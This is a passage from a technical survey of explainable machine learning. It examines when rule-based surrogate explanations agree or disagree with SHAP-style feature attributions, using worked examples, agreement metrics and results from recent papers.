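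The example is less clear about the reasons. A random forest, another collection of decision trees, predicted how dispersed the agents would be mainly from population density. A nearest-neighbour model, which predicts from the most similar past cases, seemed to use most of the settings. However, its typical error was 11.75, compared with 6.86 for the forest, and the two models' importance scores came from different formulas. The contrast therefore does not show that equally accurate surrogates used different features.

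To detect such differences, Saves and colleagues propose an explanation consistency score based on normalised discounted cumulative gain, a measure of ranking quality. In its usual form, it takes the absolute attribution scores from one model and the order from another:

$$\text{NDCG}(a,b)=\frac{\sum_j s_{b(j)}/\log_2(j+1)}{\sum_j s_{a(j)}/\log_2(j+1)}.$$

Here *s* is a feature's absolute score for model *a*, and *a(j)* and *b(j)* are the features the two models rank *j*th. Saves and colleagues average over the cases and then over both choices of reference model.

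For the denied loan applicant, the scores were 6, 4, 2, 1 and 0. With the original model as the reference, a surrogate that swaps the top two features gets 9.22/9.95, or 0.93. One that reverses the entire order still gets 0.57, so, as with rank-biased overlap, a score that looks high may not indicate much agreement.

Ideally, engineers would compare a surrogate's attributions with the simulator's, but SHAP needs thousands of model evaluations for each case. Another of the paper's simulators, of a hybrid-electric aircraft, takes two to five minutes per run. At two minutes each, 2,000 runs would take almost three days. Comparing surrogates with each other is easier, but it helps only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake.

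### When two methods make independent mistakes

Suppose a model has ten features and, for each case, exactly one of them should rank first in the explanation. Two methods each identify that feature 70% of the time. When a method is wrong, it is equally likely to pick any of the other nine, and the two methods' errors are independent.

Both methods are right in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases. Both are wrong in 9% of cases, but they name the same wrong feature in only a ninth of those, or 1% of all cases. They therefore agree half the time, and when they agree they are almost always right:

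$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{agree})=\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2/9}=\frac{0.49}{0.50}=0.98.$$

This is a big improvement on the 70% that either method achieves alone, and it is the best argument for paying attention to agreement.

Now suppose that in 20% of cases a shared flaw sends both methods to the same wrong feature. For each method to be right 70% of the time overall, it must be right in 87.5% of the remaining cases. If its other mistakes are still independent, both methods are right in 0.8 × 0.875² = 61.25% of all cases. They agree on a wrong feature in the 20% with the shared flaw and, by coincidence, in another 0.14%. The calculation becomes

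$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{agree})=\frac{0.6125}{0.6125+0.20+0.0014}\approx 0.75.$$

Agreement now raises the chance of being right by only five percentage points. The results below are for other sizes of shared flaw, with each method still right 70% of the time.

| Cases with a shared flaw | How often the methods agree | How often they are right when they agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% | 98% |
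| 5% | 57% | 90% |
| 10% | 65% | 84% |
| 20% | 81% | 75% |
| 30% | 100% | 70% |

The methods agree more often as their agreement becomes less informative. In the last row they always agree, and a second method adds nothing.

An analyst can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether two methods share a flaw. Two independent methods that are each right 90% of the time would also agree in about 81% of cases, and when they agreed they would be right 99.9% of the time. With the 20% shared flaw, the methods agree just as often, but they are right in only 75% of the cases where they agree. To tell these situations apart, an analyst needs to know something about how the methods go wrong.

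The result also depends on the mistakes being spread evenly over nine features. In practice, both methods may confuse the right feature with one that is closely correlated with it. If every mistake goes to the same runner-up, two 70% methods agree in 58% of cases and are right in 84% of those, even if they make their mistakes independently. For weaker methods, agreement can make an answer less likely to be right. If each is right only 30% of the time and always names the same runner-up otherwise, an answer they agree on is right 16% of the time.

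All of these calculations assume one correct top feature. Two explainers that measure different things can disagree without either being wrong, as the lender's attributions did when the reference applicant changed.

### Flaws that rules and attributions share

Rules and attributions can share mistakes, even though they look very different, because both often depend on the same data. In the lender's records, missed payments and overdraft fees are interchangeable, so a rule learner may choose the fees. Conditional Shapley values may also give the fees a high score, and the two explanations would then agree on a feature that the model never uses. Marginal Shapley values would not give the fees a high score, so the choice of attribution method affects which errors a check for agreement can catch.

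Both may also rely on unrealistic inputs. Anchors and common versions of LIME and SHAP change some features of a case while holding others fixed. If a lender recorded applicants' ages, this could create a 22-year-old with a 30-year credit history. The training data contains no one like that, so the model's predictions may be strange, and both explanations could present them as normal. Saves and colleagues warn that when the inputs to an engineering system depend heavily on each other, such combinations can lead to physically impossible attributions.

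Finally, the rules and attributions may come from the same queries to the model. If an analyst derives both from the same small sample of inputs and outputs, a chance pattern in that sample can affect both. The 16 surrogates of the segregation model all learned from the same 250 runs, so none had information about the settings that those runs missed. The problem is worse if the analyst computes attributions for the surrogate instead of the original model, because even perfect agreement with the surrogate's rules is then evidence only about the surrogate.

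Drawing separate samples and replacing missing values in different ways would make the methods less dependent on each other, but not fully independent, because they would still be explaining the same model with data from the same source.

A recent comparison of explainers shows how hard it is to recognise a shared flaw in real results. In *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*, Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026) studied neural networks that make predictions from relational databases, which store data in linked tables. They used four databases, covering clinical trials, physics papers, Formula 1 races and social events, with up to 140 columns each. For each database they chose one classification task and one regression task, in which the model predicts a number, and ran the main comparison with two types of network.

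None of the four explainers produced rules, so the study is only indirectly relevant to agreement between rules and attributions. One explainer, single-column ablation, replaces a column with typical values and measures how much the predictions change. Two others estimate Shapley values, one by sampling random orders of the columns and the other with Kernel SHAP, which fits a weighted regression. The last, mask learning, searches for a small set of columns that together preserve the predictions.

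Ablation and the two Shapley methods often ranked the columns similarly, while mask learning frequently gave a different ranking. The first three methods all replaced missing columns with averages for numbers and text, medians for dates and the most common value for categories, whereas mask learning mixed in values from other rows. The three methods might therefore agree because they use the same replacement values. But mask learning might also differ because it looks for columns that are sufficient as a group instead of measuring each column's separate contribution. The study does not distinguish between these two explanations.

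Agreement is more persuasive when it includes a method that works differently from the others. For one network that predicted Formula 1 drivers' average finishing positions, all four explainers gave their highest score to drivers' positions in earlier races, although mask learning gave other columns the same score. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues point out that this result also matches intuition, which makes it plausible. But only mask learning's agreement provides some evidence against a flaw in the replacement values that the other three explainers share.

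The type of task affected agreement more than the type of network did. Most of the explainers agreed closely on regression tasks and much less on classification tasks. Higher agreement for one set of explanations than for another might therefore simply reflect the type of task. Even the two Shapley methods sometimes ranked columns differently after their estimates had settled. Since both were estimating the same quantities, at least one must still have been inaccurate.

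Levi-Yosefi and colleagues also checked the rankings with removal tests like the two applied earlier to the loan denial, first replacing the highest-ranked columns and then all the others. Explainers with similar rankings generally got similar results. This is almost guaranteed, because the tests depend only on which columns are in the top group, so two explainers that choose the same columns get the same result even if those columns are poor choices.

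Explainers with different rankings sometimes got similar results too. In one task, a network predicted how many patients in a clinical trial would have serious adverse events. Kernel SHAP and mask learning had a similarity of 0.68 for the top 20% of columns, on a scale where 1 is full agreement, but their removal results were close. Different groups of columns can carry much the same information, so a low agreement score does not show that either explanation would do badly on a removal test. The tests also used the same replacement values as the three similar explainers, so they could not rule out a flaw in those values.

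### A check without human labels

Human evaluation of explanations takes time and money, and its results can be hard to interpret. *Unifying VXAI* cites research in which people's ratings of the same explanation varied with the task and with their cultural background. Even a careful reviewer may not be able to tell whether an explanation that looks wrong is wrong. If an explanation attributes a loan denial to the applicant's phone number, the explainer may have made a mistake, or the lender's model may really be using phone numbers. A reviewer who rejects the explanation as implausible might overlook a serious fault in the model.

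Agreement avoids this problem because it does not depend on whether a feature seems sensible. If the rules and the attributions both identify the phone number as important, an analyst has a reason to investigate. But *Unifying VXAI* also finds that few automatic metrics have clear thresholds for what counts as good, so people who replace human judgement with a number must still decide how high it should be. None of the metrics in its framework test a surrogate against known ground truth. The review suggests this is because several equivalent surrogates may exist, which would make it hard to call one correct.

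The computation required can still be considerable. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues proved that calculating exact Shapley values for database columns is intractable under their definition of a column's effect, even for a linear model. Among the approximations, Kernel SHAP was typically 37 times faster than sampling random orders, and single-column ablation was about nine times faster than Kernel SHAP. They conclude that ablation can often replace the Shapley methods. Agreement is good evidence for that conclusion because it shows that a faster method reproduces the results of slower ones. It does not establish whether either method correctly describes the network.

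Hemker and colleagues used their feature alignment score to evaluate CGXplain, a rule extractor they tested on the FICO credit data. They compared the feature ranking from the rules with an attribution ranking for the network.

CGXplain finds its rules by column generation, because the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of conditions and a program can't consider them all. It starts with a short list of rules and uses linear programming to choose a combination that makes few errors without becoming too large. It then solves a second optimisation problem to find a rule outside the list that would improve the result, adds it to the list and repeats. Users can set separate penalties for the number of rules and the number of conditions.

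Hemker and colleagues ran the experiment on five datasets, randomly splitting each into training and test data five times. Besides the credit data, they used telescope measurements of particles (MAGIC), two sets of breast cancer records with about 1,000 features each (Metabric-ER and Metabric-Hist) and an artificial dataset (XOR). For feature alignment, they compared the decompositional version of CGXplain with ECLAIRE, the best of the earlier methods that use a network's hidden layers. ECLAIRE learns its rules from decision trees.

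| Dataset | CGXplain fidelity | ECLAIRE fidelity | CGXplain rules | ECLAIRE rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XOR | 92.4% | 91.4% | 3.6 | 87 |
| MAGIC | 91.5% | 87.4% | 7.4 | 392.2 |
| Metabric-ER | 94.7% | 94.7% | 5.9 | 48.3 |
| Metabric-Hist | 89.6% | 89.4% | 6.8 | 30 |
| FICO | 92.4% | 84.9% (probably) | 5.1 | 161 |

The paper almost certainly swaps the fidelity and accuracy figures on FICO for ECLAIRE and C5.0, a decision-tree method. It reports 66.5% fidelity and 84.9% accuracy for ECLAIRE, and 72.7% fidelity and 81.8% accuracy for C5.0. The network itself was only slightly more than 70% accurate, so if the printed figures were right, two surrogates that copied it badly would have exceeded its accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

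CGXplain had higher feature alignment than ECLAIRE on all five datasets, and Hemker and colleagues put the improvement at 10–20%. On Metabric-ER, both methods had a fidelity of 94.7%, so feature alignment revealed a difference between the two sets of rules that fidelity did not. This is consistent with the argument for a second check. CGXplain's optimisation also had no term that rewarded agreement with SHAP or LIME, so it was not trained to achieve the higher score.

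But the attribution ranking in this experiment combined SHAP and LIME scores. A higher alignment score shows only that the rules were closer to that combination, which may differ from what the network used. SHAP and LIME can share flaws, and they can also disagree, in which case a combined ranking may not match either. The two rule extractors also produced very different numbers of rules. MAGIC has only ten features, so ECLAIRE's 392 rules could easily mention all of them, and their ranking would then depend heavily on how the analyst converted rules into feature scores. Some of CGXplain's advantage may come from its short rule sets.

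Repeated runs of CGXplain on the same network gave identical rules, while ECLAIRE's rules changed between runs. CGXplain's consistency removes one source of random disagreement, but a consistent method can still make the same mistake every time.

The XOR dataset makes it possible to compare agreement with something closer to the truth, the formula that determines the labels. Only the first two of the dataset's ten features affect the correct label, which is positive if exactly one of them rounds to 1. Hemker and colleagues report that CGXplain recovered almost the exact thresholds behind the labels. It would be useful to check whether the combined SHAP and LIME ranking also put those two features first. Even then, the formula would be an imperfect guide to the network. The rules matched the correct labels in 96.7% of cases but matched the network in only 92.4%, so the network must have departed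 from the formula in at least 4% of cases.

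## When rules copy a model's predictions but use different features

Hemker and colleagues found two sets of rules with equal fidelity but different feature alignment. This could be a rare accident or the normal result of fitting rules to a model's outputs. Kozielski and colleagues investigated the question on 30 datasets after finding no earlier research on whether rule-based surrogates make decisions on the same basis as the models they imitate. In their experiments, ordinary rules copied the models closely but shared few of their top features. Some of that gap comes from how they measured it, and some from features that can substitute for one another.

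### Three conditions for an ideal surrogate

Let *M* be the model, *R* the rules, *F* the set of features that each uses, and *fo* the order of those features by importance for a case *x*. For Kozielski and colleagues, an ideal surrogate satisfies

$$R(x)=M(x),\qquad F(R)=F(M),\qquad fo(R,x)=fo(M,x)$$

for every possible case. The rules must make the same decisions as the model, use the same features and rank them in the same order.

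A short set of rules is unlikely to meet this standard. A random forest may use almost every feature in at least one of its trees, so the rules would have to mention almost every feature too. The order *fo(M, x)* also has to come from an attribution method, because a complex model doesn't show it directly, and different methods may give different orders.

The experiment used looser tests. Kozielski and colleagues compared features with the Jaccard index and their order with Kendall's tau, both described earlier. For decisions, they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects fidelity for the agreement expected by chance. This is how often the surrogate and the model would match if each kept its own mix of outputs but the outputs were unrelated. The correction matters when one output is common. A surrogate that approved all 200 of the invented lender's applicants would have a fidelity of 77.5% without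 using any feature, but its kappa would be 0. The three-condition rule has a fidelity of 97.5% and a kappa of 0.93.

### Close copies with little overlap

The 30 datasets had 540 to 34,465 rows and 3 to 561 features. On each, Kozielski and colleagues trained a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a support vector machine, which separates classes with a boundary as far as possible from the nearest cases. They kept 20% of the rows for testing.

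They then compared several ways of learning rules from the models' decisions and chose one that builds a separate rule for each training case. It starts with an empty rule, tries conditions on every feature, adds the one that gives the highest precision and repeats. If two conditions are equally precise, it takes the one that covers more cases. Finally, it removes unnecessary conditions.

These rules reproduced the models' training decisions almost perfectly, with a mean kappa of 0.99 or 1. On test data, the mean was 0.82 to 0.83. The other ordinary rule learners scored between 0.82 and 0.84. With two equally common classes, a kappa of 0.82 corresponds to a fidelity of 91%.

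The features matched far less well. The table gives the mean Jaccard index between each rule's features and the model's top features. Guided rules, explained below, use a ranking of the model's features as they grow.

| Model | Kappa of ordinary rules on test data | Overlap, ordinary rules | Overlap, rules guided by a global ranking | Overlap, rules guided by local rankings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
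| Random forest | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Support vector machine | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.71 | not computed |
| Gradient boosting | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

For random forests and support vector machines, the median overlap of ordinary rules was 0. The upper quartile was 0.33 for all three types of model, so in about three quarters of the comparisons, at most half of the features were shared.

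These figures are hard to compare with chance agreement, which depends on the number of features. If a rule names two features at random, its expected Jaccard index with the model's top two is 0.30 when there are five features and 0.07 when there are 20. The datasets have 3 to 561 features, so an average of 0.18 could be better than chance on some and worse on others.

Kozielski and colleagues also trained rules on the original labels, without showing them the models' decisions. On test data, the chosen method's rules had a kappa of 0.84 with both the random forests and the gradient boosting models, slightly higher than the 0.83 and 0.82, respectively, for rules trained to imitate those models. Imitation helped with support vector machines, where it raised kappa from 0.76 to 0.83. But for the other two types of model, most of the match on new cases seems to come from the rules and the model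 having learned the same task, so the rules may match the model's predictions without having copied its reasoning.

### Growing rules from an importance ranking

Kozielski and colleagues changed how the rules grow so that the rules' features would better match the model's. The guided program begins with conditions on the model's most important feature, then considers the top two, then the top three, and so on. It removes unnecessary conditions at the end, as before.

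They tried two kinds of ranking. The global ranking was the same for every case and came from permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values at a time and measures how much worse the model performs. The local rankings came from SHAP and could differ from case to case. SHAP took too long for the support vector machines, so those have only a global result.

Guidance raised mean overlap from 0.18–0.25 to 0.68–0.76 and mean tau from 0.11–0.15 to 0.68–0.78. It also reduced kappa, slightly with local rankings and more clearly with the global one. Some reduction is to be expected with a global ranking, because it steers every rule towards features that matter on average, even where another feature determines the prediction.

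When guided by local rankings, rules could use many more of the model's top features and still copy its decisions nearly as well. The ordinary search did not favor such rules because it selects for precision, regardless of which features provide it. The high overlap is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the same ranking was used to guide the rules and to score them.

Kozielski and colleagues also compared guided rules with anchors. Anchors scored between 0.34 and 0.52, while guided rules scored between 0.72 and 0.78 on the same data. The anchor scores are not comparable with those for the ordinary rules, though they may look better. Computing anchors took too long on larger datasets, so this comparison used only 21 of the 30 datasets and left out all five with more than 100 features. Rules overlap more by chance when there are fewer features to choose from.

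### How the scoring affected the gap

Each ordinary rule explained a single case, but Kozielski and colleagues scored these rules only against the global ranking. A rule could correctly name the feature that decided one applicant's case and get no credit because that feature rarely matters for other applicants. Scoring against local rankings would not necessarily have raised the overlap. Anchors scored lower against the local rankings than against the global one, with 0.34 versus 0.52 for gradient boosting and 0.42 versus 0.44 for random forests.

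Kappa, the fidelity measure, also reflects how well the whole rule set copies the model, whereas overlap was measured one rule at a time. When several rules cover a case, they vote on the decision, and together they may use more of the model's top features than the single rule chosen to explain that decision.

Setting *k* by the length of each rule avoids penalizing short rules, but it can also give a rule a higher score just for being long. In a case study on credit applications, Kozielski and colleagues listed SHAP rankings of ten features for two predictions, with three rules for each prediction. We can calculate the overlap scores from those lists.

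| Rule | Correct prediction of "bad" | Mistaken prediction of "good" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guided rule | 1 | 0 |
| Anchor | 1 | 0.6 |
| Ordinary rule | 0.2 | 0.5 |

For the first applicant, the guided rule used the loan's duration and amount, which were the top two features. The anchor had ten conditions, one on each feature, so it would score 1 under any ranking. Kozielski and colleagues called it poorly interpretable because of its length. For the second applicant, the guided rule had a single condition, that the instalment was between 75.18 and 76.12. Instalment ranked second out of ten, but with *k* = 1 only the top feature counts, so the rule scored 0. The anchor contained three of the top four features.

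Kozielski and colleagues instead compared these six rules by the average rank of their features, and the guided rule was best both times. Neither measure is obviously right. The average rank favours a rule with one highly ranked feature, even if the model needed several others for its decision. A rule that depends on an instalment falling within a range of less than one unit looks more like a quirk of the data than a description of how the model assesses credit.

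The more recent *CyTReX* (Popoola, Bhattacharya and Govindarasu, 2026) also uses a variable *k*. It describes a system that explains alerts about possible attacks on networks of solar panels, batteries and similar equipment. The system counts the distinct features in the surrogate rules and compares them with the same number of top SHAP features. Its consistency score gives a weight of 0.45 to overlap, 0.45 to the share of rule features that appear in the SHAP list, and 0.10 to whether the directions match. Because the two lists have the same length, the first two parts, which carry 90% of the weight, both depend on the same count of shared features.

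Popoola and colleagues also score the quality of the rules, weighting fidelity at 0.65 and the number of available rules at 0.35. The system takes the consistency score or half the quality score, whichever is larger, and uses the result to adjust the classifier's confidence. A result of 0.5 can therefore come from moderate agreement, or from rules with a perfect quality score that share no features with the SHAP list.

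### Why close copies use other features

A rule can leave out a feature that matters in only a few cases and lose very little fidelity, as the lender's three-condition rule does with credit history and loan amount. But the five applicants whose denials depended on those features are left without a correct explanation.

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) shows how an average error can hide a poor match near the point being explained. Burger trained a neural network on two features, picked 50 points close to its decision boundary and fitted a simple surrogate around each. The mean squared difference between the surrogate's probability and the network's was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the explained point. Points that close made up about 4% of the normally distributed samples, so they hardly affected the average.

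Burger also scored each surrogate against a constant prediction, where 0 means no better than the constant and 1 means a perfect copy of the model. The surrogates averaged 0.74 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.26 near the point. A surrogate with good overall fidelity may therefore give little information about the features that matter at the boundary, where a small change could reverse the decision.

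Even in the same region, surrogates that use different features can copy a model equally well. In another experiment, Burger explained 250 predictions of a random forest trained on census data, using LIME's fitting procedure and several ways of sampling nearby cases. Changing the sampling altered the surrogates' coefficients and feature rankings without a comparable change in how well they matched the forest on new samples. These surrogates were linear, but a rule learner that selects rules for matching the model's outputs can also pick different features and match equally well.

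*CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that choosing features by SHAP rank instead of at random did not improve surrogate fidelity on average. Fidelity changed by −0.16 percentage points over 30 combinations of dataset and model, with a 95% interval from −1.77 to +1.35. This suggests that knowing a model's important features may not be essential for copying its outputs. However, it is only indirect evidence about rules, because the choice determined which features to vary when collecting the model's outputs, and the surrogates could still use any feature.

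A correct rule and correct attributions can include different features for the same prediction, so low agreement does not always mean that the surrogate is at fault. But it can also be a sign that someone deliberately built a high-fidelity surrogate that leaves out features the model uses and makes the model appear fairer than it is. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) discusses this risk.

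### A rule that uses a near-duplicate

The most common innocent cause is correlation between features, which a very small model can illustrate. Suppose a model takes two binary features and outputs the first, so *f* = *x*₁. Each feature equals 1 half the time, and *x*₂ equals *x*₁ in 98% of cases.

The rule "if *x*₂ = 1 then 1, otherwise 0" has a fidelity of 98%, but it doesn't mention the only feature the model uses, so its overlap with the top feature is 0.

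How poorly the rule matches the Shapley values depends on which kind we use. When both features are 1, the model outputs 1. Its average output is 0.5, so the two features' Shapley values must add up to 0.5. The table shows the value *v(S)* for each set *S* of present features. For marginal Shapley values, we draw the absent feature independently of the present one. For conditional Shapley values, we draw it from cases that match the present feature.

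| Features present | Marginal value | Conditional value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *x*₁ | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. If we know that *x*₂ is 1, then *x*₁ is also 1 in 98% of real cases, so the expected output rises to 0.98. With independent draws, knowing *x*₂ tells us nothing. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be added gives the marginal scores

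$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-0.5)+(1-0.5)\bigr]=0.5,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.5-0.5)+(1-1)\bigr]=0,$$

and the conditional scores

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-0.5)+(1-0.98)\bigr]=0.26,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.98-0.5)+(1-1)\bigr]=0.24.$$

The example comes from *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023), which leaves the probability of a match as a variable *p*. The conditional score of the unused feature is then ½(*p* − ½).

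The rule's only feature is irrelevant according to the marginal scores but receives 48% of the credit under the conditional scores. The overlap with the top feature is still 0 because that feature scores slightly higher than the rule's feature (0.26 versus 0.24), so a small estimation error could change the overlap to 1.

When a model's output is numerical, a feature the model doesn't use can rank first even if the scores are exact. Taufiq and colleagues also studied the model *f* = *x*₁ with two normally distributed features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If the features have a correlation of 0.9, then in a case where *x*₁ = 0.5 and *x*₂ = 1, we would expect *x*₁ to be 0.9 from *x*₂ alone. The conditional scores are 0.05 for *x*₁ and 0.45 for *x*₂, while the marginal scores are 0.5 and 0. A rule that mentioned only *x*₂ would overlap perfectly with the conditional ranking and not at all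 with the marginal one, even though the model, data and rule are the same.

Sampling error adds to the problem. In another test by Taufiq and colleagues, the features again had a correlation of 0.9, and the model output 1 whenever *x*₁ was above 0.5. A rule that checked *x*₂ instead would match this model in about 87% of cases. When they estimated conditional values for 500 cases, *x*₂ ranked first in roughly a quarter of them. They attribute this to the correlation, but the correlation can't explain it alone. With exact values and a model that outputs only 0 or 1, *x*₂ can come very close to *x*₁ but never rank above it, so the estimates probably put near-ties in the wrong order. An overlap score based on those rankings would be partly random.

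### Which Shapley values to use

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that marginal and conditional values are guaranteed to be equal only when the features are independent. Features in real tabular data are rarely independent, so anyone who measures agreement has to choose between the two.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither marginal nor conditional values are better in general, and that the choice should depend on the purpose. In their credit risk example, a rejected borrower wants to know what the lender's model responds to. Marginal values are the better guide here, because the model ignores *x*₂ and changing it would not help the borrower. In their biological discovery example, a biologist may care more about which genes carry information about a disease than about which of two correlated genes the model used.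 Conditional values suit that purpose better, and a rule that uses *x*₂ could be a useful finding.

Conditional values may also be useful in lending. Suppose a model uses an applicant's neighbourhood but not their race, and neighbourhood is a close proxy for race, as it was in redlining. Marginal values give race a score of 0, but conditional values can give it a substantial one. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that some researchers consider this an advantage because it can reveal indirect influence. The paper also finds serious problems with both methods. Conditional values require a further model of how the features are related, and marginal values depend on the model's outputs for combinations of feature values that may never occur.

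In the near-duplicate example, the program finds the marginal value of *x*₂ alone by setting *x*₂ to 1 and drawing *x*₁ independently. The two features differ in half of the resulting inputs, compared with 2% of real cases. Preserving the correlations doesn't guarantee realistic inputs. When Burger generated artificial census records from a normal distribution, 73% broke a physical constraint, for example by having negative capital gains, whether or not the sampling preserved the correlations.

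Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise, ManifoldShap, which draws absent features as marginal values do but discards inputs outside the region where real data is common. In their experiments, correlations affected it much less than conditional values. Instead of choosing between the marginal and conditional formulas, users must choose how rare an input has to be before the explanation ignores it. In the near-duplicate example, the scores depend on that choice. If the region includes mismatched pairs, the scores are 0.5 and 0, as with marginal values. If it excludes them, *x*₁ and *x*₂ get 0.25 each.

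Analysts can compute agreement with both marginal and conditional values to help identify why a rule scores poorly. If the rule scores poorly against marginal values but well against conditional ones, it probably uses a feature correlated with the one the model uses. If it scores poorly against both, correlation is a less likely explanation.

### The right features with the wrong logic

Agreement can also be perfect when the rule is useless. Suppose a model computes XOR, so it outputs 1 if exactly one of two features is 1, and all four combinations are equally common. A surrogate uses the rule "output 1 if both features are 1, otherwise 0".

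| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Model | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rule matches the model in one row out of four, so its fidelity is 25%. A surrogate that always output 0 would have a fidelity of 50%. Yet the rule uses exactly the same two features as the model. When both features are 1, each has a Shapley value of −0.25, and any feature that the model ignored would have a marginal Shapley value of 0. The rule's two features are therefore the top two, so feature agreement is 1. Because these two features are independent, their marginal and conditional Shapley values are the same.

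Reversing the rule's outputs gives "if both are 1 then 0, otherwise 1", which has a fidelity of 75%. Adding a second rule, "if both are 0 then 0", brings it to 100%. All three surrogates use the same features, so unsigned measures give them the same agreement score despite their different fidelity. A signed measure could detect the original rule's error when both features are 1, because the rule predicts 1 while both attributions push towards 0.

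### Four combinations of fidelity and agreement

Either score can be high while the other is low, so an analyst needs both. The table gives an example of each combination and the use it supports.

| Fidelity | Agreement | Example | What the analyst can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | The lender's three-condition rule | Use the rule to predict the model on similar cases, and treat its features as likely reasons that still need testing |
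| High | Low | The *x*₂ rule for *f* = *x*₁ | Use the rule to predict the model while the correlation lasts, but don't present it as the model's reasoning |
| Low | High | The "both are 1" rule for XOR | Use the features as a starting point for better rules, and ignore this rule's predictions |
| Low | Low | A rule that copies *f* = *x*₁ by checking an unrelated coin flip | Discard the rule |

High scores on both fidelity and feature agreement are the best result, but they describe the surrogate as a whole. For example, the three-condition rule doesn't explain the denials of the five applicants who were denied for other reasons. High agreement also doesn't show whether the thresholds are right or whether the attributions and the rule share a flaw.

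When fidelity is high and agreement is low, the most useful cases to examine are those in which the rule's feature and the model's top feature have different values. The *x*₂ rule matches the model's prediction in 98% of cases, but it is wrong whenever *x*₁ and *x*₂ differ. If the two features matched in only 80% of next year's cases, the rule's fidelity would fall to 80%. An analyst who finds no cases in the data where the features differ can create some, though the model may never receive such inputs in practice. Until the model has been tested on such cases, the rule may be good enough for predicting the model's workload or approval rate, but not for telling applicants why the model rejected them.

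When fidelity is low and agreement is high, it makes sense to keep the features and learn new rules from them. This works immediately for XOR, because the two features are enough to copy the model perfectly. If no rules on those features copy the model well, the model probably uses a feature that the attribution ranking placed too low, or the rules are too simple to express how the features combine.

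Low scores on both are evidence against the rule but not against the attributions. In the coin-flip example, the marginal values correctly give all the credit to *x*₁, and the disagreement comes entirely from a bad surrogate. An attribution method can therefore get a low average agreement score just because it was compared with poor rules.

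## Why correct rules and correct attributions can disagree

Poor surrogates, correlated features and noisy estimates all cause disagreement between rules and attributions. But the two explanations can identify different features even when the rules and Shapley values are exact and the features are independent, because they describe different properties of the model. A rule gives a set of feature values that is enough to fix the prediction, while a Shapley value gives the amount by which one feature shifts the model's output on average. A feature can therefore matter a lot by one measure and not at all by the other.

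### What is enough to fix a prediction

The rules in this section are abductive explanations, the minimal guarantees introduced with the loan example. In symbols, a set of features *S* is sufficient for the prediction *f(x)* if, for every possible input *z*,

$$z_i=x_i\ \text{for all}\ i\in S\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(z)=f(x).$$

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if we remove any feature from it. One prediction can have several, and they can differ in size. Each corresponds to an if-then rule with a precision of 100%.

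*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) describes an abductive explanation as an answer to "Why?" and a contrastive explanation as an answer to "Why not some other prediction?". A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that someone could change to get a different prediction.

A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant if it belongs to none. An irrelevant feature doesn't belong to any contrastive explanation either, so it is never needed to keep the prediction or to change it.

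The invented lender's denial of the applicant with 13 points has only one abductive explanation, which consists of missed payments, debts and income. The two-year credit history is therefore irrelevant to the decision, yet its Shapley value of 1 is correct because the short history did add a point. If the rejection notice listed the four highest-scoring features, the applicant could wait years for a longer credit history, apply again with everything else unchanged and be denied again.

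Credit history is irrelevant only to this prediction. It is relevant for the five applicants whose short histories and large loans brought them to exactly 10 points.

### A function with four features

In the loan example, the irrelevant features at least rank below the relevant ones. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, give an example where they don't. Their function, which they call $\kappa_{I4}$, has four binary features:

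$$\kappa_{I4}(x)=\begin{cases}x_1\wedge x_2 & \text{if } x_3=0\\ x_1 & \text{if } x_3=1 \text{ and } x_4=0\\ x_2 & \text{if } x_3=1 \text{ and } x_4=1.\end{cases}$$

The symbol ∧ means "and", so the first line is 1 only if both features are 1. At the point (0,0,1,1) the third line applies, and the output is 0.

If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 0, all three lines give 0, so features 1 and 2 are sufficient. Features 2 and 4 are sufficient too. If *x*₄ is 1, the second line can't apply, and the other two give 0 whenever *x*₂ is 0. No single feature is enough, and every other sufficient set contains one of these pairs. The prediction therefore has exactly two minimal rules:

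- if *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 0, then 0
- if *x*₂ = 0 and *x*₄ = 1, then 0

Each rule covers 4 of the 16 possible inputs and is right on all 4. A surrogate that used either rule alone, outputting 0 where the rule applied and 1 everywhere else, would match the function on 10 of the 16 inputs. Coverage, precision and fidelity are therefore the same for both rules and give no reason to prefer either.

To compute the Shapley values, we need the function's average output when some features are fixed at their values in (0,0,1,1) and every combination of the others is equally likely. The table shows how this average changes after also fixing feature 3, which is in neither rule. The last column is the weight from the Shapley formula.

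| Other features fixed | Average with feature 3 free | Average with feature 3 fixed | Change | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.375 | 0.5 | +0.125 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 | +0.125 | 1/12 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.25 | +0.125 | 1/12 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.5 | +0.125 | 1/12 |
| 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 |
| 1, 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | +0.25 | 1/12 |
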